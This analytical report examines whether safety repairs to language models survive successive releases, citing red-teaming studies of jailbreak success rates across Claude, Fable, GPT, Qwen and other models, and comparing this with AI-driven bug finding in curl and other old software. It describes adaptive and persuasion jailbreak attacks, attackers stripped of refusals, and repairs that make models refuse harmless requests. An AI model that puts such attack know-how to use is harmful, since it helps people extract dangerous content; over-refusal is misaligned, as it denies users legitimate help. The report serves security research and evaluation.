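Repairing a language model usually means training it further, which changes its weights. A model that its developer keeps is therefore less like OpenBSD's old code than it might seem, even though nobody adds new features to finished weights.

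### How repairing a model differs from patching a program

A programmer patches a program by changing the faulty lines and leaving the rest as it was. The repair usually works; Neuhaus and Plattner found that most vulnerabilities needed fixing only once. A model has no faulty lines to change. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a red team finds a prompt that draws a harmful answer, it may not know how often that prompt would work, why it worked or which other prompts would do the same. People may even disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Retraining on the example adjusts weights that the model also uses for everything else, so the effects can spread well beyond that prompt.

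A repair sometimes also protects a model in cases the training did not cover. Microsoft post-trained its Phi-3.5 models only in English, yet the red team found that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. In *Safin-1.5* (2026), a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a model on attacks that had worked against it. The success rate of a type of attack that was absent from the training fell from 82% to 6%, but the team had used this attack to choose between candidate versions, which makes the result look better than it is. A fairer test is an attack spread over several turns of conversation, which the team used neither to train the model nor to choose a version. Its success rate fell from about 65% to 32% in the final version, though the team had also removed some dangerous knowledge from that version. If one repair can block many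 related attacks, a model has fewer separate weaknesses than a count of successful prompts suggests.

Other repairs are narrow. *AutoRed* (2025) retrained one of Meta's Llama 3 models on 2,000 automatically generated attacks, mixed with 7,000 ordinary instructions. The model improved markedly on a test whose prompts resembled the training examples in style, and the paper attributes the gain to that resemblance. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a model that usually refused illegal requests made in text but often complied when they came through an image. Its safety training had evidently not covered both routes.

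Retraining can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. In the Shanghai experiments, the share of such requests that the model fully answered fell from 88.4% to 85.6% in one version and from 95.2% to 86.8% in another. Four leading models from other companies scored between 98.8% and 100% on the same test. In ordinary software, fixing a memory error does not normally make the program reject valid input.

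Repairing a model by retraining it may also depend on a second model. In a common form of post-training, a reward model scores the main model's answers, and the main model learns to give answers that score well. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that the reward model can fail to penalize the same harmful answers that the main model gives. If it scores such an answer highly, further training reinforces the weakness it was supposed to remove. They therefore repair the reward model first, then use it to retrain the main model.

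Finally, later training can undo a model's repairs, as when researchers stripped a Llama 3 model of its safety training. The Shanghai team measured how much of one kind of repair survived ordinary updates. The original model answered 82.6% of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology correctly, where guessing would give 25%. A standard method of removing knowledge cut this to 56.9%, but ordinary post-training brought it back to 81.7%, so only 3.4% of the removal survived. For hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, 43.6% survived. When the team instead moved the dangerous knowledge into parts of the model that could be detached before release, about 90% of the removal survived in both subjects.

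These figures concern knowledge, and resistance to jailbreaks may be more or less durable. If that resistance is as fragile as the knowledge, keeping the same base model would not be enough to preserve it.

### Weaknesses without a patch

Some weaknesses may be impossible to repair. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, whereas small code changes can often fix those in software. Their main example is images altered so that a classifier misreads them, a problem researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress.

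Ordinary computing also has weaknesses that can't be patched. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the protocol that routes traffic between internet networks, which is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. In both cases, the industry blocks known attacks and adds other safeguards around the weak part. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI, and suggest recording an unpatchable weakness as a class and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. A developer can then fix individual vulnerabilities without eliminating the underlying weakness.

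After testing more than 100 products, Microsoft's red team similarly concluded that "the work of securing AI systems will never be complete". Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training can make that prompt harder to find but cannot eliminate it. The team still recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models, to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. They hope prompt injection will become as manageable as the buffer overflow, a memory error that plagued software in the early 2000s. Programs still have buffer overflows, but layered defences and safer design now largely contain them.

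If what matters is the effort needed to find an attack, repairs can keep making a model safer even when its weaknesses are endless. Suppose that repairs have removed every attack that takes less than ten hours to find. Countless harder ones remain, but most attackers will give up before they find one. Replacing that model with one that again allows an attack found in ten minutes loses valuable protection, however many weaknesses either model has in total. Replacement would lose nothing only if the repairs had not made the next attack harder to find.

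### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

The direct test is to attack one model, repair it, attack it again with the same effort, and see whether new failures become rarer. Liang and colleagues come closest to this test, using a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their automated attacker builds requests from a fixed set of topics, personas, goals and tactics, and favours the choices that have worked before. In the second round, the rate at which it found failures fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. Removing the remaining failures would have made the model refuse more harmless requests.

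If each round counts as one unit of time in Lohn and Jackson's formula, this steep fall corresponds to an *α* of about 3.9, near the top of their range for simple automated testing. Two points are too few to establish a curve, but the comparison suggests a reason for caution, since an attacker with a fixed set of attacks may run out of new ones to try long before it has found all the model's weaknesses.

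An older experiment with programs that play the board game Go shows how this can happen. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained a program to withstand an attacker, trained a new attacker against the improved program, and repeated the cycle until the program's win rate levelled off. They could still train a new attacker that exploited the final version. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a weakness should be easier to recognise and fix there than in a chatbot.

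Later rounds can also find weaknesses that the repairs created. *MART* (2023), an early method for language models, updates the attacker along with its target in every round because new weaknesses may emerge after each update. The Shanghai team also collects fresh attacks against each new version. It mixes examples from earlier safety training into later rounds, and compares helpfulness with the original model's so that small losses cannot add up unnoticed. But it reports results only from before and after the whole process, so they don't show whether failures became rarer from round to round.

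*Enmo Safety* (2026) covers more rounds, seven on Claude Haiku 4.5, but had few failures to study. Its researchers added rules to the model's instructions instead of retraining it. They accepted only two changes, both meant to stop the model refusing harmless tasks. Unsafe behaviour went from one case in about 90 to none, which is too small a change to interpret. They rejected two other rules that would have raised it to two and three cases, so even a repair made by adding a rule can do harm.

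None of these studies is a good test of whether repairs use up a model's weaknesses. A good test would take the same large model through many rounds of attack and repair, bring in new attackers each round, hold their effort constant, and check that old repairs still worked and that the model still answered harmless requests. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to do all of this. The testers would also need a rule for deciding when two prompts exploit the same weakness. Otherwise, the count of new failures would depend mainly on how narrowly they defined a weakness.

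## Whether measured robustness rises from one version to the next

Attacking one model repeatedly would show whether repairs accumulate, and comparing successive models under the same attacks shows whether they survive a release. The newer model should often do worse if releases discard hardening, and usually do better if developers keep the gains and add to them.

### Three Anthropic models on the same requests

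The most detailed comparison is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which is independent of Anthropic. Franco used an automated attacker to try to get each of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to comply with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from fraud to malware.

All three models faced two types of attack. In adaptive search, the attacking model repeatedly revised its attempts based on the target's replies. In one-shot persuasion, it reframed the request once and got no feedback. Each target faced 15,652 attacks, one of each type per request. A scoring model flagged apparent successes, and five judge models from five companies reviewed them. An attack counted as successful only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful.

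| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date in 2026 | 28 May | 9 June | 1 September |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both types together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, was the easiest to break. Its overall rate of successful attacks was three times Fable 5's, and with this many attacks the difference is far too large to be chance. Persuasion accounts for about two thirds of the extra successes. Only the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is a replacement, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 belong to different product lines and came out twelve days apart.

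The three models also failed on different kinds of request. The table pools both types of attack.

| Category of request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Discrimination, insults and hate | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Bad advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
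| Misinformation and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

The models differ more on narrower subjects. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and on developing software exploits (21.9%), where both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%). Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation (21.7%), where it did worse than the other two.

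Both Fable models have low cybersecurity rates, which fits the view that some hardening survives a release. Anthropic may have carried Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers over to Fable 5.1.

In child safety, the success rate of adaptive search attacks fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, which Franco reads as evidence that targeted repair works. But successful persuasion attacks rose from 1 to 34, so the total number of successful attacks barely changed, from 77 to 75. If Anthropic did repair this weakness, the repair worked against adaptive search but not against persuasion.

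### Empty replies and strict judges

Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the attacks, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Because a model that returns nothing cannot give a harmful answer, Franco also calculated success rates among the attacks that drew a reply.

| Success among attacks that drew a reply | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
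| One-shot persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Most of Fable 5's advantage disappears under adaptive search. Franco concludes that Fable 5 looked stronger there mainly because it often declined to respond, but that the difference under persuasion is a real regression.

The first conclusion understates Fable 5's robustness. An attacker who gets no reply has failed, whether the model or a classifier stopped the exchange. The attacks that Fable 5 answered were also presumably the ones that looked most innocent, so a fairly high success rate among them is unsurprising. The success rate across all attacks is a better measure of what attackers can obtain.

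Silence makes a model less useful if it also stays silent when people ask harmless questions. The study did not include harmless requests, so it can't show whether Fable 5 was overcautious. Anthropic may have deliberately made Fable 5.1 more willing to reply. If so, some of the rise in successful attacks would come from making the model more helpful, not from accidentally losing an earlier fix.

The ranking also depends partly on how many judges must agree. Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold. Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, but Fable 5.1 does worst at three or more. When all five must agree, the rates are 1.37% for Opus 4.8, 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash called only 20% of the flagged replies harmful, compared with 58% to 67% for the other four judges, so a unanimous verdict depends heavily on Gemini.

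Nobody checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale. In a small sample, about a fifth of the replies that the judges had marked as harmful opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the attacker wanted. A human or automated judge that read only the opening would have missed them.

### The change of attacker

The study's main weakness is that Franco changed the attacking model between the two Fable tests. The first attacker was Qwen3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, altered to remove its refusals. By the time Fable 5.1 came out, that attacker was no longer the strongest available, so Franco used a similarly altered version of the newer Qwen3.8. The study therefore didn't test the first attacker against Fable 5.1 or the second against the earlier Fable.

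| | Older attacker | Newer attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | not run |
| Fable 5.1 | not run | 8.19% |

Franco acknowledges that rerunning the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would show whether the rise comes from the attacker or the model. If the newer attacker broke Fable 5 about 8% of the time, the whole rise would come from the attacker, while a rate of about 3% would mean that nearly all of it came from the model. Franco offers three reasons to think that the attacker does not explain the whole rise.

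The first is that a stronger attacker should raise success rates about equally for both types of attack, whereas the rate for persuasion rose far more. This is doubtful because adaptive search lets a weak attacker make up for poor attempts by trying again, while persuasion allows only one attempt, so a more skilful attacker might well gain most from persuasion. Franco adds that the gap under adaptive search vanishes among attacks that drew a reply, but the study's figures for those attacks still differ, at 9.74% and 12.07%.

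Franco's second reason is that Fable 5.1 did better on child safety under adaptive search, and a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer. The better result suggests that Anthropic improved something, but the new attacker could still have been stronger.

The third reason is that the attackers are closely related models of similar size, with 32 and 27 billion parameters. This reason carries more weight because persuasion succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, and a new generation of a similar attacker would have to be vastly more persuasive to explain that alone. Part of the rise is probably real, but nobody can say how much, and Franco also defends only the claim that the rate rose, not the size of the increase.

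Another change may instead have lowered Fable 5.1's measured success rate. In the adaptive search against Fable 5.1, the attacker also served as the scoring model. The judges confirmed 94% of the successes it flagged, compared with 60% of those flagged for Fable 5. The higher share may mean that this scorer passed over borderline successes.

### Successive models in Cisco's tests

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by the network equipment company Cisco, used the same method to test 15 commercial models, including four pairs of successive models. Each model faced 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 466 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt. The tests left out the extra filters and instructions that a finished product might have.

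| Older and newer model | Success with single prompts | Success in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 4.74% → 2.74% | 23.50% → 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 2.19% → 3.64% or less | 11.16% → 16.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | both under 4% | 12.97% → 13.36% |
| Amazon Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | 63.61% → 34.05% | 28.87% → 7.89% |

In three of the four pairs, attacks in conversations succeeded more often against the newer model. With about 466 attacks per model, the changes for GPT and Sonnet could easily be chance. The five-point rise for Opus is less likely to be, though attacks within the same conversation are not independent, so the true margin of error is wider than the number of attacks suggests. Amazon's improvement is too large to be chance. In these tests, Amazon's newer model was clearly more robust than its predecessor, Opus's was probably less robust,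 and GPT's and Sonnet's were about the same.

The GPT pair also shows that whether robustness appears to rise can depend on the test. Single prompts worked about 40% less often on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-5.2, a drop too large to attribute to chance, but adaptive attackers did no worse. OpenAI may have trained the newer model to resist familiar prompts without making it more resistant to attackers who change their approach.

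A model's settings can affect its measured robustness more than a new version does. The attacks in conversation succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 43.47% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 88.30% with it off. That difference is larger than any between successive models in the table, so a tester who compared an old version in one mode with a new version in the other would learn very little about the release.

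Conley and Chang recommend holding back a release for review if it does more than three percentage points worse on any of the attack techniques and subjects that caused the most failures. They chose three points because it exceeds the largest margin of error for a whole model under single prompts (2.11 points). But the rule applies to much smaller groups of prompts. For a group of 200 prompts with a 25% success rate, the margin is about six points, so the rule would raise many false alarms. It would also allow a model's failure rate to rise from 2% to 4.5%, more than double, without triggering a review.

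### Improvement over longer spans

Studies that cover several years of models report more favourable results. Using 60 harmful questions, *JailMeter* found that attacks succeeded less often on newer Llama and GPT models, and the fall was clearest within a single family.

*JailMeter* defines success more strictly than many earlier tests, counting an attack only if the reply fully answers the original harmful question. Some attack methods did much worse under this rule than their inventors had reported, because they changed the question so much that the model answered a different one. On 330 replies labelled by hand, eight existing judging methods were right between 29% and 81% of the time, compared with 97% for *JailMeter*'s own. A trend assembled from papers that each used a different judging method would therefore be close to worthless.

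The study also supports Bullwinkel and colleagues' point that some small models resist complicated attacks only because they cannot follow them. This can hide progress in a more capable successor's safety training.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, ran 13 attack methods on ten models released from 2023 to 2025. The attacks pursued 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public test set published in early 2024. Their average success rate on the four older models ranged from 41.6% for Llama 3 8B to 61.9% for Mistral 7B. The rate was much lower on three of the six newer models, at 16.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

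The improvement was far from universal. Two of the newer models, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, averaged about 62%, as bad as the worst of the older ones. Alibaba's earlier Qwen2.5-Max had averaged 35.1%. One adaptive attack never worked on Qwen2.5-Max but succeeded 95% of the time on Qwen3-235B. The two Qwen models differ in more than age, so age may not explain the whole gap, but they show that a developer's later model can be much easier to break than its earlier one.

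### Did the newer models train on the test?

HarmBench was public before most of the newer models came out, so their developers could have trained on it. To check for this, Xu and colleagues wrote new harmful goals that overlapped as little as possible with HarmBench and repeated the attacks. They also trained two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, on HarmBench to see how much that would help. The table shows the averages of their results.

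| | HarmBench goals | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same two after training on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 22.8% |

The newer pair kept most of its advantage on goals that were probably not in its training data, and training the older pair on the test did not make it as robust as the newer pair. Xu and colleagues conclude that the progress comes mainly from better data, training and red-teaming, not from leaked test questions.

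Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Training on HarmBench closed about 70% of the gap between the older and newer pairs, so exposure to the test could in principle account for much of the improvement. The training helped almost as much on the new goals, which means that the older models had learned something more general about refusing rather than simply memorising the questions.

The newer pair was also among the most robust of the newer models. Xu and colleagues retested nine of the ten models on the new goals, and the averages for all nine are less impressive. On HarmBench, attacks succeeded 55% of the time on the four older models and 40% on the five newer ones. On the new goals, the averages were 48% and 42%, so the newer models' advantage shrank from 15 points to 6.

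Neither check covers the attack methods. Xu and colleagues changed the attacker's goals but used the same 13 published methods. A model trained to recognise those methods would do well on both sets of goals, even if it remained vulnerable to new methods.

### How a long improvement can include many setbacks

Robustness can rise over years even if it sometimes falls from one version to the next. Suppose that each release lowers the attack success rate by an average of 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the changes are independent and normally distributed, a release has about a 31% chance of being worse than its predecessor. Over ten releases, the expected improvement adds up to 20 points, while the standard deviation grows only to 4 × √10, or about 12.6 points, so the tenth successor has only about a 6% chance of being worse than the original model.

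With these invented numbers, nearly a third of releases would be setbacks, but anyone comparing models several years apart would almost always find progress. A study of adjacent versions and a study of distant ones could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

Changes in method could produce the same pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the newer models did better partly because their developers had trained them to reason about safety rules before answering. Such a change can help every later model, much as adopting Rust improved new code in Android. Between such advances, each release may become more resistant to some attacks and less resistant to others, with little change overall.

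Comparisons over long periods also tend to mix companies. Comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows the difference between OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2025, but not what either company kept when it replaced a model. The trend within the GPT and Llama families in *JailMeter* is better evidence that developers build on what they have learned, though it can't show whether they lost other fixes between versions.

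### Why fixed, public attacks favour newer models

The simplest reason scores can rise without a gain in robustness is that developers can train on the test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) withhold the exact attacks used in their *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* because developers could train against public prompts and tune their models to public judges. MLCommons is an industry and academic consortium that develops shared tests for AI.

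Newer models would do better on a published test even if nobody trained on it, because people publish attacks that worked on the models of the time. Suppose an old model and its successor each have 1,000 weaknesses, 300 of which they share. A red team finds 100 weaknesses in the old model and turns them into a test. All 100 attacks work on the old model, but only about 30 work on the new one. The success rate falls by about 70%, although the two models are equally weak. If the team had built its test by attacking the new model, the old one would have looked better.

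Attacks rarely carried over between generations of Gemma, which shows that this bias can be very large. The bias also affects the drops in attack success that OpenAI reports between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 on attacks it had found earlier.

Old test sets eventually stop showing differences between models. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, an entry in a Stanford database of AI tests, describes a set of 995 prompts taken from conversations in which people had attacked earlier Anthropic models. Testers have run the prompts on 81 models, and the database marks the set as saturated. In Franco's study, attacks using fixed, well-known disguises succeeded only 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the time on Fable 5, in nearly 47,000 attempts on each. Both models would have appeared almost unbreakable on a test made up of such attacks, but adaptive search broke them 8.52% and 5.02% of the time.

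Training on known attacks can even distort a carefully designed test. Maple and colleagues send each harmful request to a model twice, once plainly and once as part of a jailbreak, and report the difference as the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies to jailbreaks.

Across eight downloadable models, unsafe replies averaged 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, possibly because they had learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. Such a model would also refuse a harmless request in the same form, and might still comply with a new kind of jailbreak.

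The gap between a model's rates of unsafe replies to jailbreaks and to plain requests can mislead a tester who compares two versions. If the old model gives unsafe replies to 10% of plain requests and 20% of jailbreaks, its gap is 10 points. If the new model's rates are 4% and 16%, its gap is 12 points, although it is safer in both conditions. A fair comparison therefore needs both rates as well as the gap.

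Private tests reduce the first problem. Gray Swan, a security company, keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* secret and runs each new release on the same set. In November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of working on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan draws its attacks from public red-teaming competitions. If contestants found them on earlier models, newer models still have an advantage, even though their developers cannot train on the exact prompts.

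Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the newest public comparison on 1 December, a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. Four of them are public, and Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to test whether models still refuse under common types of attack. The index also includes harmless requests, so a model can't get a top score by refusing everything, but it gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones.

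This design makes the index useful for choosing a model but less suited to tracking which red-teaming gains survive a release. A newer version could score higher because it resists more attacks, refuses more plain harmful requests, or answers more harmless ones. Newer models have also had more opportunity to train on the questions in the public evaluations. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, and downloadable models without safety classifiers. A commercial model's score could therefore rise between versions because the model improved or because the developer put a better filter around the same model.

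### A comparison that would isolate the effect of replacement

An outside tester could determine much more reliably whether robustness changed with a release. Both versions would need to be available at the same time with the same settings, and every attacker would need the same number of attempts against each. To remove the advantage a new model has against old attacks, the tester would develop fresh attacks on each version separately and then try each set on the other version.

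The tester should also run each version twice, because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Some refusals will therefore seem to have been lost between versions even if nothing has changed. Suppose the new version complies with 200 requests that the old one refused, but the old version, when run again, complies with 150 requests that it refused the first time. Chance could then explain most of the apparent losses. The test should also include harmless requests, to show whether a version is safer only because it refuses more.

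Finally, people should check a sample of the judges' verdicts for each version. Maple and colleagues found that their automated judges tended to label safe replies as unsafe, and the judges' error rate was still above target. If a new version writes longer or more cautious refusals, the judges may make more mistakes on it than on the previous version.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by the attacker's cost. When a tester uses the same search for attacks on two versions, a change in that cost shows directly whether the new version is harder to attack, whereas a small difference between two low success rates may not.

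Even a perfect outside test would measure only the combined effect of everything that changed in a release. To isolate the effect of replacing the base model, the developer would have to test each base model with each version of the post-training, keeping any classifiers the same. The success rates here are invented.

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 6% | 3% |
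| New base model | 9% | 4% |

Users would see only the change from 6% to 4% and would conclude that the release had improved security. But with the old post-training, moving to the new base model raises the rate from 6% to 9%, so the same post-training protects the new model less well. The new post-training more than offsets this increase. On the old base model, though, it would have lowered the rate to 3%, so changing the base model still adds one percentage point.

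Only the developer can make this comparison, because outsiders have neither the unreleased combinations nor the training data. Chang and colleagues' experiment with 150 tiny models comes closest to the first column of the table, because it applied the same safety training to different base models. A company could likewise start with small versions of its old and new base models before paying to repeat the post-training at full size.

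## Whether an unchanged model becomes easier to break

A developer worried about losing repairs could keep its old model in service. The weights would not change, so every repair would remain, but attackers would keep getting better.

A test shows what its testers could find with the tools and time they had. Suppose red-teamers have removed every attack on a model that takes less than 100 hours of skilled work to find. An attacker who works at their speed needs at least 100 hours to find another, but one with a new tool that makes the search ten times as fast may need only ten. In general, if testers have removed every attack that takes them less than *T* hours to find, and attackers now work *s* times as fast, the easiest remaining attack takes at least *T*/*s* hours. On an unchanged model, *T* stays the same while *s* grows, so the original minimum of *T* hours holds only against attackers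 no faster than the testers. Even *T*/*s* may be too high, because a new tool may also find kinds of flaw that the earlier testers would have missed at any speed.

The best evidence of how much this matters comes from mature software. In 2026, AI made bug hunters much more effective within months, and much of the code they searched was old.

### Old flaws in curl

The program curl, with its code library libcurl, transfers data over the internet. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that libcurl has thirty billion installations. For each confirmed vulnerability, the project traces the release that introduced it, which shows how long the flaw went unnoticed.

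In *Approaching zero bugs?* (April 2026), Stenberg used these ages to test whether AI tools were close to finding every flaw. If they were, they would soon run out of old flaws, and the age of new finds should fall towards zero. His earlier figures, for comparison, come from *fixed vulnerabilities were once created* (2021), *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024) and *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025). The latest ages come from his weekly email of 8 May 2026.

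| Date | Vulnerabilities found so far | Average age when found | Median age when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | – | over 7 years | – |
| December 2024 | 161 | – | 7.1 years |
| July 2025 | 167 | about 8 years | about 6 years |
| May 2026 | 188 | 8 years | 7 years |

The ages have not fallen. The figures cover all the vulnerabilities found so far, so they change slowly, but the average would have dropped from 8 years to about 7.1 if the 21 vulnerabilities added between July 2025 and May 2026 had all been in brand-new code. It stayed at about 8, so the new finds were probably about as old as the earlier ones. Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, but conceded that one project is weak statistical evidence.

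His data also show that known vulnerabilities accumulate in software that nobody changes. In July 2025, no release of curl had more than 87 known vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *A curl mountain movie* that by the end of June 2026, version 7.34.0, from December 2013, had 101. The project had found 39 vulnerabilities in the meantime, and at least 14 of them must have been in that release. Anyone still running it had the same code as a year earlier but at least 14 more publicly described vulnerabilities, while people who had kept updating had the fixes.

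One of the flaws found in that period was 25 years old. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the June 2026 release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one introduced in version 7.7 in March 2001. The flaw let some programs using libcurl reuse a connection even though their security settings had changed. OSV's *CURL CVE 2026 8932*, an entry in an open vulnerability database, credits the discovery to Joshua Rogers of Aisle, a company that makes AI tools for finding and repairing flaws. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic's Mythos had searched curl and found a single bug, which did not mean that curl had almost no flaws left to find.

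By November 2026, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Its previous record for a whole year was 24, and in April Stenberg had expected about 50. Most of the new ones are minor. When Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in early November, Stenberg and the other maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. But in September an Anthropic researcher using the same service had reported a flaw that, in rare conditions, would let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The project had given only two other vulnerabilities such a high severity rating since 2021.

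Future vulnerability counts from curl will be harder to interpret. The maintainers, overwhelmed by reports, have raised the threshold for calling a flaw a low-severity vulnerability, so a drop in 2027 might partly reflect the new rule. They also refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to get some rest, so a chart of reports per month would make July look like the safest month in years. The OpenBSD results have a less extreme version of this problem, because the search effort behind them wasn't measured.

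### The surge across all software

The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-month. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. According to Clubic, attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. If that figure applies to both years, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

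Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, analysed the public records behind such totals. New records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. October 2026 had 16,949, more than four times the monthly average of a year before. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% to 56%.

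How much of this is due to AI is uncertain. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but most records list no tool at all. At curl, all of the hundreds of reports in recent months involved AI to some extent. More people are also looking for flaws. The records credit 2.6 times as many finders as a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups with no earlier credit. The effect on unchanged code is the same whether AI made experienced finders faster or let newcomers in.

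The newly found flaws are in both old and new code, with a shift towards old code. Among flaws whose age is known, people reported serious ones at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of that increase came from the general rise in reports, but the share of old flaws also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. These figures depend heavily on the Linux kernel, because researchers can date most kernel flaws but only 2% to 3% of those in other software.

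This weakens the claim that old code is safer without overturning it, because old code can remain safer than new code while becoming less safe than it was. Suppose that in 2025 people found 10 flaws per million lines in new code and 2 in old code, and that a year later they found 40 in new code and 16 in old. Old code would still be safer, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5, and its users would face eight times as many discovered flaws as before. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published a count per line for 2026.

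Repairs still made the code safer, as the studies of ageing code suggest, because an AI tool in 2026 cannot find a flaw that was fixed in 2005. But a long quiet period did not mean that no flaws remained. Lbath and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in code that specialists and fuzzers had examined for years, and that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed.

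### A burst or a lasting change

The surge could be temporary. AI tools may be finding flaws that accumulated over decades, and once developers have fixed them, old code would be stronger than ever. Mozilla's prediction that defenders will find all of Firefox's defects is consistent with this view, and Lbath and colleagues cite other practitioners who expect the surge to end once the tools have searched existing code.

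Alternatively, age may no longer give lasting protection. Each generation of tools would find flaws that the last one missed, so a period with few discoveries would mean only that people had found what the current tools could detect. Stenberg expects future tools to find bugs that current ones miss, though he also mentions a suggestion that discoveries will level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing. The fuzzing precedent is not very reassuring, because Alexopoulos and colleagues found that fuzzers were still finding very old flaws in a heavily fuzzed part of Linux.

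Both accounts predict that many old flaws will be found in the middle of a burst, so the data from 2026 cannot yet show which is right. The steady age of the flaws found in curl shows only that the clearing is unfinished. Lbath and colleagues see no sign that flaws are running out in the code they could date. They also sketch a scenario in which the surge peaks and then declines with a half-life of 10 to 24 months, based partly on what happened after earlier audits and the arrival of fuzzing. A year after the peak, people would still be reporting flaws at 44% to 71% of the peak rate, so even if the surge is a burst, that may not be clear for several years.

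Duplicate reports offer an earlier clue. In October 2026, it emerged that three parties had reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and Stenberg says that curl now easily gets detailed duplicates. By an older estimate, other people rediscovered only about 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year. Under Geer's frog-counting method, more overlap implies that fewer flaws remain. But the method assumes that the searches are independent, which they are not when searchers all use the same few AI models. Those searchers may keep finding the same flaws while many others remain.

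Even a burst of discovered flaws makes code stronger only if somebody fixes them. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed just 5% to 26% of the flaws sent to them in bulk, a problem that predates AI. Companies that searched their own code did much better, and three of them shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. An AI developer has the same advantage with a model it runs itself, if it is willing to change the model or the defences around it.

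### Software that is never old

If age no longer protects code, a developer might do better to discard it before anybody has studied it. In his April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier imagines AI writing programs on demand for one person or organisation, who may delete them after use. Outside attackers usually couldn't get the code, and any flaw would last only as long as the program. Because everyone's programs would differ, an attacker couldn't use the same flaw against millions of victims.

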